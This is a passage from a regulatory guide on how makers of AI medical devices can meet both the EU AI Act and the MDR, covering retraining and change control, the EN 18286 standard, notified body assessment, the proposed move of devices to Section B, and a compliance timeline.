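| Retrain, then test every group against thresholds set beforehand | Verification and validation (7.3.6, 7.3.7) | Test lead from outside the training team |
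| Update the risk file and the clinical evaluation | Risk management, clinical evaluation | Risk manager and clinical lead |
| Decide the legal status of the change | Compliance strategy | Regulatory affairs |
| Update the technical documentation, instructions and device identifier | Document control (4.2.4) | Regulatory affairs |
| Release the new version | Product release | Person responsible for regulatory compliance |

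The law lets the company decide on most of these signatures. The last one reflects Article 15 of the MDR, which requires the person responsible for regulatory compliance to ensure that the company checks conformity before release. The device identifier is easy to forget, but the MDR requires a new one when a new or modified algorithm changes the software's performance.

The legal status of the change depends on three similar-sounding tests.

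| Test | What triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4)) | A change that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15, or any unforeseen change of intended purpose | New conformity assessment |
| Change to an approved device (MDR, Annex IX, section 4.10) | A change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use | Notified body's approval |
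| Significant change in design (AI Act, Article 111(2)) | Such a change on or after 2 August 2028 to a model first sold before then | The high-risk rules start to apply |

Device companies often call the MDR test "significant change", although the MDR uses that phrase mainly for older devices in its transition period. Section 4.10 applies to class III devices and some implants. The app could well be in class III, because a missed melanoma can kill. If so, the company would need approval, because the retraining was meant to change the app's performance. For a class IIa or IIb app, the duty to inform the notified body comes mainly from section 2.4 of the same annex, which covers changes to the quality system and device range, and from the contract with the notified body.

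The AI Act test is harder to apply. Under Article 3(23), the change must actually affect compliance, but Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the Article 3(23) wording, a developer could argue that the app met the requirements before retraining and still meets them, so nothing relevant has changed. However, the retrained app relies on new data and new test results to show that it complies. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu is clearly not a substantial modification, but a cautious company would treat unplanned retraining on new data as one unless its notified body agrees otherwise in writing.

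MDCG calls substantial modification an autonomous concept, so assessing a change under the MDR doesn't settle whether it is a substantial modification under the AI Act. The Commission has to issue guidelines, which CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described in June as still in development. Until they are issued, companies should write their own criteria into the change procedure, with a few worked examples.

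The third test could give a company that sells an older model a reason to release a bias correction in July 2028 or not at all, because releasing the same correction in September could bring the whole app under the high-risk rules. The MDR limits this incentive because it still requires the manufacturer to correct an unsafe device.

If a hospital retrains the app on its own patients' data and the result is a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of the modified system. The original manufacturer must then give the hospital documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access. The manufacturer should decide in advance whether its licence permits retraining.

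#### Changes planned in advance

A company can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the original technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, such changes are not substantial modifications if the system continues to learn after release. MDCG says they also should not count as changes to the certified device under section 4.10 of the MDR annex.

This is less clearly helpful for the skin-lesion app, which learns only when the company retrains it. The definition in Article 3(23) offers a better argument because it excludes any change foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself. The company should still get the notified body's agreement, since the MDR has no express rule on planned changes.

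Annex IV, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, so writing only "we will retrain periodically" would not be enough. The plan for the app might permit retraining on new images from listed camera types, but not a new architecture, new users or new kinds of lesion. Each new version would have to meet the risk file's thresholds at the same confidence level and flag no more harmless lesions than before.

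The plan also needs a rule for failed attempts. A model with a true sensitivity just under the required 90% has about a 5% chance of detecting 29 melanomas out of 29. If the company trains ten such models and tests each on 29 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. Reusing the same cases does not solve the problem, because developers gradually tune their models to those cases. The plan should limit the number of attempts, supply fresh test cases and require an explanation of each failure. Every planned change still goes through ordinary design control.

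### Whether to adopt EN 18286

A manufacturer can write these additions from the legal text, or it can follow EN 18286:2026, the first European standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it therefore gain a presumption of conformity.

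That presumption covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It does not cover the content of that documentation or the requirements for data, human oversight and accuracy. It covers risk management only in part. Article 17(1)(g) requires the quality system to include the Article 9 process, so EN 18286 can support a claim that the system includes this process, but not that the risk file is adequate.

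CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as not specific to any sector. It names ISO 13485 as a system that companies can extend, but its correspondence tables cover only ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Device companies therefore have to make their own comparison. ISO 13485 has an annex that compares its clauses with the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, so a team can map EN 18286 to ISO 9001 and then to ISO 13485, checking by hand where device requirements are stricter.

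Official and commercial advice differs mostly in emphasis. MDCG stresses avoiding duplication, while OpenRegulatory and the Johner Institute focus more on what existing systems lack. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS valued the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 for turning Article 17 into concrete controls that a company can implement and audit.

Working from the legal text costs less at first and keeps the vocabulary familiar. It makes most sense for a company with one AI device and a mature quality system. But the company must persuade the auditor that it meets each of the thirteen aspects, without a presumption of conformity to rely on. EN 18286 takes more work because the company has to meet all of its mandatory clauses, including any that are more detailed than the law.

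For most companies with several high-risk devices, the extra work is probably worth it. They should add the clauses of EN 18286 to their existing ISO 13485 procedures, since a second manual would have no benefit, and keep a table showing where each clause went. They may have to revise the procedures and table later, because the Commission must now request standards that support joint compliance with the AI Act and product law.

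### Relief for smaller companies

The Digital Omnibus on AI widened the concessions for smaller companies. Article 17(2), which makes the quality system proportionate to the provider's size, now names small mid-caps as well as small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and small mid-caps fewer than 750, with financial limits for both. Once the Commission has produced a simplified form for the Annex IV information, both groups may use it and notified bodies must accept it.

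Article 63 goes further, but only for SMEs, which may meet certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified manner. Previously, only microenterprises could do this. The Commission's guidelines are to specify which elements. An SME with partner or linked enterprises cannot use this option, so a start-up that is 25% owned by a large device company would not qualify. Stakes held by venture capital funds often don't disqualify an SME.

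Article 17(2) lets providers implement the quality system in proportion to their size, but device companies will probably gain less from this than other AI providers. Under the MDR, a ten-person company with a class III app still needs a rigorous quality system, and Article 17(2) also requires the "degree of rigour" necessary for compliance. Small device companies can realistically simplify by writing shorter procedures and having fewer separate roles.

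### Signs of a poor integration

An auditor can check the integration by tracing one retrained model's records back from release. In a poor integration, the records lead to a separate AI manual that no device procedure mentions. The change form has no field for the dataset version, so nobody can tell which images were used to train the model on sale. No reasons are recorded for the decision that the change was "not substantial", or regulatory affairs dated the decision after the release.

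Other signs appear outside the change record. The comparison table lists ISO 13485 clause 8.4 as the data management procedure. The accountability matrix assigns all thirteen aspects to the same quality manager, who has never met the data scientists. The supplier file contains a signed agreement with the packaging printer but none with the model supplier. If the complaints team cannot explain when to refer a case to the lawyers, the Article 73 procedure is probably not followed in practice.

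## Getting the combined system assessed, and planning while the law may change

A manufacturer of a high-risk AI medical device needs only one notified body assessment to cover both laws. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer follows the procedure that the MDR or IVDR already requires for the device's class, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it.

### One assessment for two laws

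The European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 43(3) in July 2026. The notified body must now assess the AI system against Articles 8 to 15 and the quality system against Article 17 as part of its usual audit and documentation review.

The explicit check against Article 17 is new. The original Article 43(3) applied only the parts of Annex VII that concern technical documentation, so a manufacturer could have argued that no outsider had to review the thirteen aspects of its quality management system listed in Article 17. The legislature called the amendment a technical correction, but it rules out that argument.

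Annex VII contains the AI Act's own assessment procedure. Article 43(3) applies these parts of it to devices:

| Point of Annex VII | What the notified body may do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Assess the quality system against Article 17, and review later changes to the system or to the list of AI systems it covers |
| 4.3 | Examine the technical documentation and, where its task requires it, the full training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote access |
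| 4.4 | Demand more evidence or tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| 4.5 | Examine the model itself, including its parameters, if all other reasonable means have failed and it gives reasons |
| 4.6, fifth paragraph | Explain what is wrong with the training data when it refuses approval on that ground; the provider must then retrain the system before applying again |
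| 5 | Visit the development site, audit the quality system periodically and run further tests |

Device companies are used to audits and requests for more evidence, but giving the notified body access to datasets and models is the larger change. A company that buys its image model needs a contract term that lets the notified body examine the model, because the supplier may be the only one with the parameters.

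Point 4.3 can give the notified body full access to the test data. When those data include ethnicity, such access is hard to reconcile with the secrecy and deletion rules in Article 4a, and neither provision mentions the other. Before it deletes anything, the company should agree with its notified body on how the body will verify the results by patient group. An assessor could, for example, watch the test run and see only the totals.

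It is also unclear how many devices the notified body must examine in detail. Under the MDR, it reviews the technical documentation of every class III device, but for class IIa and most class IIb devices it reviews only a sample. Since Article 43(3) requires providers to follow the device procedure, sampling presumably extends to the AI documentation. A company with ten class IIa apps should ask its notified body, because the answer affects the cost and schedule.

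### Which notified bodies may assess AI devices

A body already notified under the MDR or IVDR may assess compliance with Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act if its existing notification shows that it meets four paragraphs of Article 31 of the Act. Paragraphs 4 and 5 require independence from providers and others with a stake in the system. Paragraph 10 requires integrity and competence, and paragraph 11 requires permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's technical requirements.

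Most device notified bodies should be able to use existing records to show their independence. Showing the knowledge that paragraph 11 requires is harder, because an authority that designated a body before 2024 could hardly have tested its knowledge of the AI Act, which did not yet exist.

These bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear what happens if a body applies on time but is still waiting for designation when the high-risk rules start in August 2028. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the body's existing power. Recital 18 describes that power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the rules start. The new Annex XIV adds to the doubt because it reserves AI Act assessments for bodies designated under the Act. The article should prevail over the recital, but a manufacturer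 would be safer with a body that has its designation by August 2028.

Notified bodies will be designated for specific product laws and types of technology, which Annex XIV lists by code. To assess the skin-lesion app, a notified body would need AIP 0111, which covers devices under the MDR, and AIH 0204, which covers machine learning on images and video. To assess a device built on a general-purpose or generative model, it would need AIH 0301 instead of AIH 0204. A notified body could therefore be qualified to assess one of a company's products but not another.

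The legislature tried to speed up designation under the AI Act. Notified bodies may reuse documents and certificates from their device designation. They may also submit a single application for designation under the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for it. Because the MDR and IVDR predate the AI Act, the single application may not help notified bodies for medical devices unless the legislature amends those regulations.

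### Whether there is enough time

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, estimated in a statement on the May 2026 political deal that designation procedures might begin in early 2027, once the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices, steps that Team-NB considered "unlikely to be fulfilled in time". It also expected the delay in harmonised standards to make each assessment more complex.

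Team-NB's members have an interest in easier designation, and the association wrote before the final text appeared in July. Existing notified bodies can assess AI devices, which could relieve some of the pressure. The exemption for models already on sale could also help, because not every AI device will need an assessment in August 2028. Still, an MDR assessment alone often takes a year or more, and the bodies have little experience with the new parts. Team-NB's warning is therefore a good reason for manufacturers to reserve capacity early.

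A company should put these questions to its notified body now:

- Does your current notification show that you meet the four paragraphs of Article 31, including the one on AI staff?
- When will you apply for AI Act designation, and for which codes?
- Will you assess Article 17 during our normal surveillance audit?
- Can we submit the AI documentation before all the standards are available?

If the answers are vague, the company may have to change notified bodies. That takes time, and it will be harder in 2028 if many other companies are switching too.

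### Changes the AI Act already provides for

Article 2(13) requires the Commission, by 2 August 2027, to adopt delegated acts that specify where the AI Act's duties may be limited because product law gives equivalent or better protection. A delegated act is a law that the Commission makes under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. These acts may cover Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but must not reduce the overall level of protection.

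For devices, the duties the Commission is most likely to drop are those the MDR already imposes in similar words, such as design control under Article 17. The Commission would find it harder to justify dropping data management or the assessment of risks to fundamental rights, because device law has no close equivalent. Article 2(13) does not cover post-market monitoring and incident reporting, which are in Articles 72 and 73.

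Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. An act that the Commission adopts on the last permitted day might therefore take effect only in November 2027, or in February 2028 after an extension. By then, a company aiming for August 2028 should have finished most of its work.

Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that support compliance with the AI Act and product law together. There is no date for the standards themselves. Under Recital 21, they should build on standards already cited under both sets of laws, so work based on EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, is unlikely to be wasted. A joint standard may well arrive too late for a first assessment, given that prEN 18228, the risk management standard, is still a draft.

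### The dispute over Section A and Section B

A much larger change is under negotiation. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a reform of the MDR and IVDR. In *Medical devices*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) traces the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules. The proposal would also move both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act.

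If AI medical devices moved to Section B, Articles 9 and 17 would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would instead bring AI requirements into device law through delegated acts under a new Article 5(8) of the MDR. How much of the AI Act carried over would depend on the wording of that article and the delegated acts.

#### How the proposal has fared so far

The idea has already failed once, in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament voted in March 2026 to integrate the AI requirements fully into product law, while the Council wanted to keep parallel requirements. The Council prevailed in the deal of 7 May, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026) by MedTech Europe, the medical technology trade association. Machinery did move to Section B, after pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe then called the device reform the "critical vehicle" for its demands.

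Parliament's health committee voted on its position on that reform on 3 December 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacists' journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, called the result a missed opportunity for patient safety and warned about exemptions from the AI Act. Its criticism suggests that the committee did not abandon the move to Section B, but manufacturers should check the adopted amendments to Annex I before relying on that.

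The committee's position does not change the law. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that their talks with the Commission could start at the end of the year. The Council is the main obstacle to Section B, since it insisted on Section A in May. Readers can follow the negotiations under procedure 2025/0404 (COD).

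#### The arguments

MedTech Europe wants a single route through the MDR and IVDR. It argues that device law is already rigorous, so adding the AI Act creates complexity and delays patients' access to new technology without improving protection. The claim that protection would not improve is weak, given the gaps in existing device systems on training data and discrimination. In recital 37, the European Parliament and Council describe the AI Act as complementing product law by addressing risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

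MedTech Europe's argument about procedure is stronger. Manufacturers already get one integrated assessment, but under Section A their notified bodies may need a second designation, and a retrained model has to pass each law's own test for changes. A single route could remove both burdens.

When EU health ministers met in September, the TÜV-Verband opposed what it calls a "sector exit" from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). It also objects to fewer independent checks. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the reform would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing device certificates. TÜV companies earn money from such checks, which is a reason to examine the association's argument closely but not to dismiss it.

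In its statement, Team-NB expected developers to face the same requirements in either section, because the requirements apply directly in Section A and, in Section B, the legislature would have transferred them into the MDR's and IVDR's general safety and performance requirements. If so, the move would bring less benefit than MedTech Europe hopes and less harm to patients than the TÜV-Verband fears.

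This holds only if all the AI rules are carried over into the MDR. The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, objected that the Commission's proposal only requires the AI rules to be "taken into account", which would allow weaker rules. It wants the MDR to incorporate them in full and to explicitly name human oversight and the related duties of deployers.

The rules for machinery are a stronger form of transfer. They require the Commission to adopt requirements that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, with a consistent level of protection, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the final device reform has similar wording, a manufacturer will need nearly everything it has built for Section A. But if the reform contains only the phrase "taken into account" and sets no deadline, AI devices could for a time have no specific AI requirements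 beyond those of current device law.

The reform could also take some products out of the high-risk category. TMF (2026), a German association for collaborative medical research, notes that the Commission intends to place more software in lower risk classes. Software that moved down to plain class I would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). A simple symptom diary now in class IIa might benefit from this, but the skin-lesion app probably wouldn't, since it could well be in class III.

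### Devices already on the market

The high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028 for most devices. Article 111(2) exempts device models first sold before the rules start, until their design changes significantly. The first unit must have been on the market lawfully, so a prototype or a device without its MDR certificate does not count.

A company that wants to use this rule should keep proof of the first sale and a complete record of the design as it stood on 1 August 2028. Without that record, it will struggle to show later that nothing significant has changed.

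The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The amended article does not specify whether a public hospital is a public authority for this purpose. Many European hospitals are public bodies, so a manufacturer that sells to them should plan for 2030 unless the Commission or a court rules otherwise.

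The value of the exemption depends on how often the product changes. A stable algorithm inside a scanner might benefit from it for years, while an app that the company retrains every few months could lose it with the first major update.

The riskiest case is a new device whose MDR certificate is due in the summer of 2028. If the company sells the first unit in July, the exemption applies, but if the certificate arrives three weeks late, the company cannot sell the device until it also meets the AI Act. Plans for any 2028 launch should therefore include the AI Act work from the start.

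### What to do now and what can wait

A company that waits for devices to move to Section B may be unable to launch new AI devices in August 2028 if the move does not happen. If it does happen, a company that prepared for Section A will have written some documents it did not need. The second mistake is less serious, so it makes sense to prepare for the current law while postponing the parts most likely to change.

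| Work | If devices move to Section B | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Data management procedure and dataset versions | Still needed to support claims about performance | Now |
| Tests by patient group, with thresholds and confidence levels | Still useful as evidence of safety under the MDR | Now |
| Supplier terms on data origin, testing and access for the notified body | Still needed to document a bought model | Now, or at the next contract renewal |
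| Criteria for retraining and other changes | The MDR's own change rules still apply | Now |
| Risks to fundamental rights in the risk file | Depends on the reform, but discrimination and data protection law still apply | Now, starting with the main risks |
| Full comparison with EN 18286 | May lose some of its legal value | Now for companies with several devices; otherwise after August 2027 |
| Final index to Annex IV and post-market monitoring template | Format may change | September 2027 |
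| Detailed procedure for Article 73 reports | May change or disappear | September 2027 |

The first four rows involve the most engineering work and have the longest lead times. A competent regulatory team can write an index in a few weeks, but collecting images of rare melanomas takes longer. The postponed items can't wait beyond autumn 2027, because the notified body will need them for its assessment.

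The calendar below assumes that devices remain in Section A.

| Date | Legal event | Manufacturer's step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to spring 2027 | Possible talks on the device reform | Question the notified body; start the data and testing work |
| Early 2027 | Earliest start of designations, on Team-NB's estimate | Reserve assessment capacity |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines due on integrating the two laws | Check the combined procedures against them |
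| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts due under Article 2(13) | Mark duties that may fall away, but keep them until an act is in force |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and voluntary template due on post-market monitoring | Finish the monitoring plan |
| Autumn 2027 | None | Submit the AI documentation, or earlier if the notified body accepts it |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III systems | Have triage software ready if its date is still uncertain |
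| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for AI Act designation | Obtain written confirmation that the company's body has applied |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI medical devices | Sell new models only with the combined assessment complete; control design changes to older ones |

The company can make a later move to Section B easier by organising its procedures by subject instead of by AI Act article. If the legal basis changes, the company can keep a procedure called "Training data" as it is and add an entry to the cross-reference table. It would have to rewrite one called "Article 10 compliance", along with every form and training record that refers to it.
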